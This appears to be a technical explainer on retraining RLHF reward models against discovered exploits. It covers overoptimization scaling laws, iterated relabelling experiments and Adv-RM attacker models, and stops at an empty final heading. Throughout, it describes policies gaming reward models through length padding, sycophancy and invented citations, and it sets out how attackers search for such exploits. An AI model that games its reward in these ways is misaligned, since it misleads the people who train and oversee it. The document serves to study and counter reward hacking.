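# Adversarial retraining of reward models on discovered exploits

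## What a reward model is, how it gets exploited, and how the retraining loop works

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number scoring the response. Developers use this score in place of human judgement when they train a language model, because a training run needs far more judgements than people could give. The model being trained, called the policy, gradually shifts towards responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

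A reward model's score only estimates what people want. A policy trained against that estimate for long enough starts to produce responses with high scores and poor content. One remedy is adversarial retraining, in which developers search for such responses, label them as bad, add them to the reward model's training data and train the reward model again, usually more than once.

Reinforcement learning has shifted towards tasks with checkable answers since reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 appeared, according to *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025). On these tasks, a rule-based verifier, a program that checks an answer against a reference by fixed rules, can replace the reward model. Developers still need reward models for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, because no such program can tell whether the tone is right.

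### From comparisons to a score

The training data of a reward model consists of preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that an annotator preferred. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The usual way to get from these marks to a score $r$ goes back to a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. The probability that $y_w$ wins depends only on the gap between the two scores:

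$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

If two responses to the same prompt score 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

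$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the annotator preferred the response with the score of 2, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the annotator preferred the other one, it is 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to each score equals the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly and with confidence therefore change it most. This is the basic reason to expect exploits to make better training data than random pairs, most of which the reward model already ranks correctly.

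### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model that the policy started as. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model: it averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. If the policy now writes some response twenty times as often as before, that logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.3 off the reward for it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the penalty at every token "to mitigate overoptimization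 of the reward model".

The penalty makes sense because the reward model is most reliable on text like the responses annotators compared to make the preference pairs, which typically come from the starting model or something close to it. After some training, the policy writes differently. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) describes this gap between the labelled data and the new outputs, and notes that the standard solution, collecting fresh human labels on the new outputs, takes a lot of labour and time.

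### Overoptimization

Measuring the damage requires two scores for the same outputs. The proxy reward is the trained reward model's score. The gold reward is the judgement the proxy should imitate. This is ordinarily a human judgement, which would cost too much to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of humans. They used this gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies, and could score the results with the gold model throughout.

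They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising, and that later stage is what the word overoptimization refers to. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-$n$ followed

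$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the weight of the KL penalty. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the fit was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which bends down more slowly. Larger proxies and more data both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons ranked pairs barely better than chance.

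For the retraining loop, the most important finding from Gao and colleagues is that the KL penalty did not raise the gold reward a policy could reach at a given distance from its start. In their runs, it acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits how far a policy can go into the region where the proxy fails, but it does not correct the proxy's faults.

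They use answer length to illustrate why the gold reward falls. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy then keeps rewarding length beyond anything annotators saw, and the policy learns to write longer answers. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this kind of stylistic padding the most common exploit and list sycophancy, agreement with the user whatever the facts, alongside it. They also report overoptimization in direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

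The models in the 2022 experiments belonged to the GPT-3 family and are small and old by now. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and asked how much more preference data buys. In their theory the best attainable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

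with $M$ the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Their measured peaks fitted the $\sqrt{\log M}$ part closely as $M$ went from 600 to 300,000. That is slow growth: five hundred times as many pairs lift $\sqrt{\log M}$ from about 2.5 to about 3.6. The derivation assumes, however, that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about their rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to later work. A retraining loop is adaptive collection. It tries to spend its labels where the reward model is wrong, and whether it thereby beats the slow curve is a fair way to put what its advocates have to show.

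### What counts as an exploit

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give a definition that needs only the two rewards. A response $y_1$ is an exploit if there is another response $y_2$ to the same prompt such that

$$r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(x,y_1) > r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad r_{\mathrm{gold}}(x,y_1) < r_{\mathrm{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

This definition requires only that the proxy and the gold reward rank two responses in opposite orders. Two responses of nearly equal quality can meet it by chance, so Bukharin and colleagues also use a stricter test in experiments with a gold model. The proxy must score the response above the starting model's average, and the gold score must be at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

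A reward model with no exploits is an unrealistic goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when all randomized policies are allowed, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives a policy nothing to learn from. The realistic aim of retraining is therefore to keep a given training run from reaching the exploits.

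### One round of the loop

Each round has four steps: search for exploits, label them, add them to the training data, and retrain the reward model. Suppose, for example, that annotators tend to prefer responses that name their sources, and the reward model has learned this pattern but cannot check whether a source exists.

The search for exploits starts from a set of prompts, one of which asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Among several hundred sampled responses, one falsely claims that freezing makes rice toxic and cites two nonexistent studies. The reward model scores it 2.6 and scores a correct response without citations 1.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 77 percent chance of the false response being preferred. The policy can find such exploits by training against the reward model, and so can an attacker, which is a model or search procedure designed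 to find them.

The next step is labelling. A high score doesn't show that a response is an exploit, because good responses score highly too. The correct response has to be marked as the better one, whether by a person, a larger model or a rule-based verifier. The label may also rest only on an assumption, for instance that anything an attacker wrote is worse than an ordinary response.

Developers then add the new pair to the old ones. They keep the old data because real sources improve many responses, and a reward model trained only on fake sources could learn to give lower scores to any response with a citation.

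Finally, the reward model trains on the enlarged set, either from scratch or from its current parameters. Its loss on the rice pair was 1.46 before retraining. If the correct response now scores 1.5 and the false one 0.3, the loss is 0.26. But one pair hardly determines what the model has learned. It may now penalize invented studies, years in brackets, or the word "toxic". The next round tests this. The phrase "leading nutritionists agree" may now earn the reward that fake studies used to earn. If so, the search finds it and the four steps repeat.

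Gao and colleagues calculated how repeated retraining should affect the gold reward, but did not test it experimentally. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a reinforcement learning run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two therefore gains as much as going from two to four. They expected the formula to break down once the rounds become short enough.

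### The loop as a min-max problem

The same structure exists in an older field. Image classifiers can fail on adversarial examples, pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training of a resistant classifier as a minimization with a maximization inside it: an attacker picks the change that makes the loss as large as possible, and training picks the parameters that keep even this largest loss small. For a reward model the corresponding problem is

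$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{(y^+,\,y^-)\,\in\, S(x)} -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $y^+$ is the response with the higher gold reward and $S(x)$ is the set of pairs that the searcher can reach. The inner maximization is the search, and the outer minimization is the retraining. A pair contains an exploit exactly when its loss exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a reward model that kept the inner maximum below that value for every prompt would have no exploits left within $S(x)$.

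Two things make this harder for reward models than for image classifiers. The first is labelling. An altered picture keeps the label of the original because the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. A newly written response has no existing label, so somebody has to make the judgements that the plus and minus signs in the formula stand for. The second is the search. Mądry and colleagues ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points per image and ended at nearly the same loss each time, which gave them some reason to treat it as representative of all attacks that follow the gradient. Text consists of discrete words and does not allow this kind of smooth search, so failing to find an exploit is weaker evidence that none remain. Even with the advantages of working on images, their best network for small colour photographs classified only 46 percent of them correctly under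 the strongest attack.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed "adversarial reward functions" among ten possible defences against reward hacking. It argued that a learning system is in effect an adversary of its reward function, which usually cannot respond. It suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations that the learning system rates highly and a human rates low. This agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that the paper did not explain. The paper did not implement the idea, as Bukharin and colleagues point out, and they also consider its reliance on human annotators expensive and difficult. Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) said that better reward models could in principle solve the problem, but that nobody knew whether they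 could in practice, which it called possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

Researchers have since built such loops, but they disagree about how to run them. One view is that developers should collect new labels on the policy's own outputs each round, because the reward model has to score those outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) test this view in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Bukharin and colleagues instead train a separate attacker, arguing that a model built to find exploits finds far more of them than ordinary policy training does. Hong and colleagues argue that any fixed reward model is vulnerable to exploitation, so they update it while the policy trains. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining on exploits is a one-off repair that leaves later training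 unmonitored, so they add a detector that lowers the reward for suspect responses.

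## The case for labelling the policy's own outputs again each round

A reward model can be wrong about responses in endless ways, but most of its errors never matter. Giving a high score to a page of random punctuation does no harm unless the policy starts to write such pages. People who favour relabelling therefore argue that the exploits worth fixing are the ones the policy reaches, and that the obvious way to find them is to look at what the policy writes. Meta's engineers took this view when they built Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the reward model's job as learning "human preference for Llama 2-Chat outputs rather than any model outputs".

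On this view, training the policy is already a search for exploits. Suppose the starting model writes a response that the reward model overrates once in every 10,000 tries. A thousand preference pairs contain 2,000 responses, so annotators have only an 18 percent chance of seeing it. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of whatever scores well. If the overrated response becomes a thousand times as frequent, it makes up a tenth of the policy's output, and the next thousand pairs contain about 200 copies. Annotators mark the copies down, and after retraining the exploit loses its high score. Developers don't need to build an attacker or guess the exploit in advance.

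This procedure is usually called iterated RLHF. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF Workflow* that the new data also covers more of the possible responses.

### From Atari games to chat assistants

The idea is older than chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained against it, and people kept comparing new clips of the agent's current behaviour throughout training.

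To test whether a steady supply of new clips mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The game's true score decided each comparison, which ruled out human error. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and some of the agents behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over, plausibly because clips from early in training show many lost points and few won ones. The researchers concluded that feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

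Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the loop to language models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. They had split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. Early in training, both reward models gave a policy similar scores. Later, the reward model not used to train the policy gave it lower scores than the other did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the one it was trained against. They attributed this to a shortage of data at high scores, since annotators had seen few responses like those a trained policy writes. To address the shortage, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the best policy so far, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated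 the process.

One experiment compared two training runs on equal amounts of data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from models without RLHF. The second used about 15,000 comparisons of that kind, 15,000 of responses picked by best-of-$n$ sampling and 15,000 of responses from the iterated policies. With all other settings the same, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data. The gain therefore came from the source of the responses rather than their number, but the experiment does not show how much came from the iterated policies and how much from best-of-$n$ sampling. Nor does a better policy prove that overoptimization decreased, and crowdworkers' ratings of the iterated policies still did not match the reward models' predictions.

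Bai and colleagues ran into two problems that recur in later work. First, reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so a policy that supplies its own training data supplies an increasingly narrow sample. They partly addressed this by collecting responses from several snapshots of the policy at once. Second, crowdworkers in the safety comparisons picked the more harmful of two responses, because the aim was to probe the models' weaknesses. The resulting data contained examples of what to avoid but very little about what a good answer to a delicate question looks like. Many early policies went on to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Relabelling can correct an exploit like that only if the pairs also contain a better response.

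For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. It kept collecting because, according to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it never sees the newest policy's outputs. The engineers also learned not to rely on the newest outputs alone. They trained the third version of the policy only on the best samples from the second, and it got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. They then drew on the best samples from all earlier versions, and say this fixed the problem, but give no figures. The evidence from Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude is hard for outsiders to check because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the data, models and training details were not fully accessible.

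### What laboratories have reported since

The most detailed recent account is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen generations of a model for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. In each round, users talk to the current generation and annotators compare responses in a sample of the conversations. Meta then trains new reward models on all the comparisons so far, and trains a new policy against them. The goal is to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat and how much. Meta can measure this directly by giving a new model to a random tenth or so of its users, though engagement is a questionable stand-in for quality.

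The table shows the percentage of comparisons on which successive reward models agreed with annotators, for four batches from late 2024. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
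| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each reward model did much worse on batches collected after its training. On a second set of comparisons, in which annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model got between 50 and 51 percent on the later batches, close to guessing. A reward model trained on the newer batch scored above 70 percent on it, so harder pairs cannot explain the fall, assuming the test pairs were not also training pairs. Accuracy on the old batches also held up. The table does not separate the effect of the policy's new way of writing from that of new users and topics, since both changed between batches.

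Relabelling also let Meta fix specific faults. The reward model had favoured English responses to users who wrote in Hindi. After the engineers added preference pairs to counter this bias and new fine-tuning examples for the policy, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75 to 1.5 percent on a set of hard cases.

Seven of the eight generations released after the public launch raised engagement, although other changes, such as image generation, contributed. In the exception, the twelfth, the depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9 percent. The reward model trained on user conversations scored that generation above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, against 50 to 65 percent for successful generations. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7 percent of the time. This is overoptimization, and it happened in a loop that had been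 refreshing its reward models for many generations. Nie and colleagues responded by limiting how far the policy may go within a round. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 percent and treat 65 as the ceiling. Engagement rose again in the next three generations. Because Meta combines fresh labels with early stopping, its results can't be credited to the labels alone.

Other laboratories correct the reward model during a training run. The Chinese company MiniMax used a language model as the reward model for its reasoning model M1 and found that it preferred long answers regardless of quality. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the engineers first tried to remove this bias before training, with measures such as more varied data and adversarial examples, but these frequently failed once reinforcement learning began. They then monitored the policy's answers during training and recalibrated the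 reward model as soon as the answers grew longer without getting better. This fits the case for relabelling, since the faults that mattered showed up only in the policy's own outputs, but the account includes no measurements.

Fresh labels can be produced without people. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI uses a copy of the model as a critic to compare responses to open-ended prompts. The company continuously updates the critic with results from the policy's answers to prompts whose solutions can be checked, hoping that better judgement on checkable tasks carries over to tasks such as creative writing. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to research questions and write long answers, which a grading model scores using checklists called rubrics. The rubrics also change during training, because fixed ones "do not adapt as the policy explores new evidence or behaviors".

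### A controlled test over four rounds

None of these companies could follow the gold reward throughout training, so their reports don't show how much overoptimization the loop removes. Wolf and colleagues set out to measure this in a simulation, and to find out whether the loop ends overoptimization, postpones it or brings it back in a different form each round. They took most of their set-up from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which studied overoptimization in a single round.

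Round $k$ of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Let the previous round's policy $\pi_{k-1}$ write two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. Have the gold model mark the better response in each pair. The result is a new dataset $\tilde D_k$.
3. Combine the datasets collected so far into $D_k$, and train a new reward model $\tilde R_k$ on it, always from the same initial checkpoint.
4. Combine the reward models trained so far into a single reward function $R_k$.
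5. Choose a starting policy $\pi_k^{\text{init}}$ and train it against $R_k$.

The last three steps each leave a choice open, and most of the experiments compare the options.

Developers can train the reward model on only the newest dataset, on all the datasets pooled, or on samples from every round that together equal the size of one dataset. Pooling keeps all the data, but training takes more compute with each round.

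The reward function can be the newest reward model, the average of all the models' scores, $R_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde R_i(x,y)$, or the lowest score, $\min_i \tilde R_i(x,y)$. With the lowest score, a response has to do well with every reward model to earn a high reward. Using the average or the lowest score requires running all $k$ models. Averaging the models' parameters instead gives a single model, which takes less compute to run.

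For the policy, the safest-looking option is to start again from the original model, which has had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but no reinforcement learning. The opposite is to continue from the last policy. Interpolation lies in between and moves the starting point only part of the way, with a fraction $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

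Here $\pi$ stands for the policy's parameters.

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, an open dataset of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million (160 million in a second set of runs), and the gold model had 7 billion. Each of the four rounds included 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions with both the proxy and the gold model. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one, which had four. These models are tiny by current standards, and all four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor.

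The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001. At a KL divergence of 200, it reduced the reward by only 0.02, so it barely constrained the policy. A divergence of 200 is a large change from the original model. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so each token was on average more than twice as probable as under that model.

In the first round, the gold reward rose, then collapsed, and turned negative beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, it no longer collapsed with any of the three ways of handling data, as long as the policy restarted from the original model each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward also shrank each round.

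Pooling all the data worked best, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Sampling from every round came next, slightly ahead of using only the newest data. Pooling benefits partly from having more data, since by round four the pooled reward model trains on 4,000 pairs and the others on 1,000. The stronger evidence for relabelling is that the two methods with 1,000 pairs also avoided the collapse. The first round's policy collapsed with the same number of pairs, all from the original model, so the source of the pairs must have mattered. The newest-data runs had only four seeds, but the sampling runs had eight.

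The size of the improvement may overstate the value of relabelling. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. If something similar holds for these models, the first round started from an unusually weak reward model, and almost any additional data would have helped. One round with 4,000 pairs from the original model would have been a useful control, but Wolf and colleagues do not report one. The equal-data comparison by Bai and colleagues partly fills this gap, since the mixed data gave better results there without being larger. The simulation also favours the loop because the same gold model supplies the labels and judges the outcome. Human annotators would make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit.

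With 70 million parameters, combining reward models by averaging their scores or parameters was not clearly better than using the newest one. With 160 million, averaging scores and taking the lowest score each did much better, and by the fourth round both performed almost as well as pooling the data. Larger reward models did better throughout.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Average scores understate what remained, because a few badly overrated responses barely move an average. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. The two distributions became more similar as the policy moved towards the kind of text in the reward model's training data, then diverged as it moved past that text. They diverged fastest in the first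 round, but did so to some degree in all four. This fits the rationale for relabelling, which is that a reward model is reliable near the outputs that somebody has labelled, and it means that each new training run can move the policy out of that region again.

### Why an overoptimized policy is hard to recover

The choice of starting policy had the largest effect. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Runs that handled their data the same way but restarted the policy improved every round. The reward model could therefore train a decent policy, but not from that starting point.

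Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. The basic update rule of reinforcement learning shows why that matters:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R_k(x,y) - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $b$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to the prompt. Responses above the average become more probable and responses below it less probable. Suppose a policy has learned to cite invented studies in every answer, and the retrained reward model detects this and gives all these answers a score of $-1$. The average is then also $-1$, so the bracket is zero for every response and the update doesn't change the policy. An honest answer would score well and be reinforced, but after thousands of training steps away from honest answers, the policy almost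 never writes one.

The new labels narrow in the same way. When both responses in a pair cite invented studies, the gold model can only mark which is slightly less bad. The reward model learns very little about how either compares with an honest answer, much as the safety comparisons at Anthropic had contained few good answers for the policies to learn from. Christiano and colleagues had already guarded against this kind of problem in 2017. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model for a while before the agent started learning, to make it less likely that the agent would "irreversibly" learn a bad policy.

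Interpolation improved steadily on average, but it did not recover the seeds with the worst overoptimization, and it did not catch up with restarting. It did better with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match or overtake restarting after more rounds. That seems possible, since a restarted policy has to relearn everything in a single round, which limits how much it can improve, but four rounds are too few to tell.

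### The objection that the labels come too late

Relabelling catches exploits late, because only after training has begun to reward an exploit does the policy produce it often enough for annotators to notice. By then the policy has learned the exploit and may already be in use. Meta's engineers learned how bad their twelfth-generation model was from its effect on real users.

Developers can discard an overoptimized policy and keep the preference pairs collected from it. If every round restarts from the original model, the damage from overoptimization doesn't carry over. Bai and colleagues trained a new model in each round, and each of Meta's chat characters likewise starts again from Llama 3.1. The overoptimized policy then serves only to collect data, in effect as an attacker on the reward model. It doesn't need to reach any users, because paid annotators can compare its responses before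 release.

I think this reply mostly works, but it has limits.

Restarting the policy each round discards a full training run, which wastes little compute for a policy with 410 million parameters but a lot for a large one. Restarting also removes only what is stored in the policy's parameters. Meta fine-tunes each new policy on responses that earlier models wrote and the reward model scored highly, so an exploit that the reward model still overrates can return through the training data.

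*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) takes the objection further. Apart from cost, its main criticism of iterated RLHF is that labelling ordinary samples misses rare responses that the reward model overrates. The reward model can agree with the true reward on nearly everything the policy writes before training and still make these errors, and training then steers the policy towards the overrated responses. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, reward hacking persisted when the reward model was recalibrated on ordinary samples, but decreased when the samples were chosen to include the rare, overrated responses.

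A second round of relabelling would probably catch the response that turned up once in 10,000 tries, because by then the policy would be writing it all the time. But the developers would have needed a whole training run to find an error that better-chosen samples could have exposed beforehand.

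## The case for a separate attacker that searches for exploits

Ordinary training treats a good response and a bad response the same if both score 2. The policy finds an exploit only when it happens to be the easiest way to a higher score, and a run that finds one exploit can miss many others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on the exploits from one run, and the next policy hacked it in mostly different ways.

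People who favour a separate attacker want finding exploits to depend less on luck. They train or steer a second model to produce bad responses that the reward model scores highly. This model has no other use, so it doesn't have to stay helpful, and it can run before the real policy starts training. If this works, developers can fix exploits before any policy learns them, including some that ordinary overtraining would have missed.

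The hard part is giving the attacker a way to identify bad responses. The target reward model's score can't be used for this, since an exploit is by definition a response that the model scores incorrectly. Researchers have tried using human judgment, using a second reward model, and constructing responses so that they must be bad.

### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for training reward models for agents, such as a car on a racetrack, that act in a simulated world. Christiano and colleagues had shown people clips of what an agent actually did. ReQueST instead learns a model of how the world behaves and uses it to generate sequences of states, which the agent may never have visited. A user, simulated in this work, labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.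 Four classifiers, which together serve as the reward model, are trained on the labels, and the process repeats.

Each round includes four searches. They look for the sequence with the highest predicted reward, the one with the lowest, the one on which the classifiers disagree most, and the one that differs most from everything labelled so far. Every search maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

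where $J$ measures how well the sequence $\tau$ meets the goal of that search, $p$ is its probability under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. The search for the highest reward is a search for exploits. If the user labels its result neutral or unsafe, the reward model was wrong.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner, near the goal, during training and in the upper right, near the trap, during testing. The first demonstrations showed neutral states in the corner and good ones farther up and to the right, so the reward model extrapolated high reward to states past the goal in the same direction. ReQueST's highest-reward sequences went straight to the upper right corner. The simulated user marked them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent had acted on it.

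The finished reward model detected every unsafe state, whereas a reward model trained on the agent's own behaviour detected none, because the agent never went near the trap during training. Agents that used the second model failed 75 percent of the time.

The search for exploits accounts for only part of the benefit. When Reddy and colleagues dropped it and kept the other three searches, performance on this task did not suffer, but dropping the search for disagreement hurt performance. ReQueST also did no better on this task than learning from the agent's own behaviour when the agent started from the same place in training and testing. In a car-racing game, it did better even when the starting conditions matched, mostly because the agent's own driving was repetitive and rarely left the road. In both tasks, the benefit came from covering situations that the agent rarely or never met in training.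 A language model policy keeps moving into unfamiliar situations as it trains, which is a reason to expect the idea to carry over to text.

The main practical obstacle for Reddy and colleagues' method was its need for an accurate world model, which is hard to learn for complex visual environments. Text doesn't require one, because an attacker on a language reward model can write the response directly. The cost of labels becomes the bigger problem, since such an attacker can write thousands of responses an hour.

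### Consulting a second reward model

Bukharin and colleagues replace the person with a second reward model. In their method, Adv-RM, $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the second model. In their main experiment, both train on the same preference pairs and differ only in the random seed, which determines the order of the data. Each model's scores are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

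The idea is that two such models tend to agree on responses like those in their training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If $R_1$ gives a response a high score and $R_2$ gives it a low one, the response is probably unfamiliar. It is probably also bad, because the training data contains the better kind of writing.

The simplest attack would reward the difference between the two scores. But a response with scores of 4.0 and 2.0 has the same difference as one with scores of 1.2 and −0.8, and the first may simply be excellent. Adv-RM therefore gives $R_2$ much more weight:

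$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting model's responses to the prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. The constant $C$ should make any response below the threshold worth less than any response above it. They list its value as −25, but subtracting −25 would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the calculations here use 25. With $\lambda$ at 10 and the threshold at 0, four possible responses earn the attacker the following rewards:

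| Score from $R_1$ | Score from $R_2$ | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.8 | 9.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | −8.8 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | −16.0 |
| −3.0 | −3.0 | −28.0 |

Only the first response looks like an exploit, and only it earns a positive reward. The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ordinary starting model, and trains on this reward by reinforcement learning. Adv-RM collects the attacker's responses throughout training.

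A filter then discards the weaker finds, keeping a response only if $R_1$ scores it above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting model's responses. This test is stricter than the attack reward. If the two reward models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses, $R_1 - 10R_2$ has a standard deviation of about 9.2, and a response needs a value of about 18 to pass. The first response in the table, which $R_1$ scores at 1.2, would fail. To pass with that score, it would need an $R_2$ score below about −1.7, roughly the lowest 5 percent of ordinary responses.

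Each remaining response becomes the rejected response in a preference pair. The preferred response is an ordinary one from the starting model to the same prompt, which $R_1$ scored above average but below the attacker's response. If $R_1$ gave the ordinary response 0.4 and the attacker's response 1.2, the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is 1.17, high enough to strongly affect retraining. Nobody reads the pairs before retraining, so Bukharin and colleagues rely on the attack's high success rate to keep most of the labels right.

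They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Adding more pairs led to worse policies, and they suspect the reward model overfits to the attacker's responses because those responses are not very varied. They then attack the new reward model in the same way and stop after two rounds.

### What the attacker found

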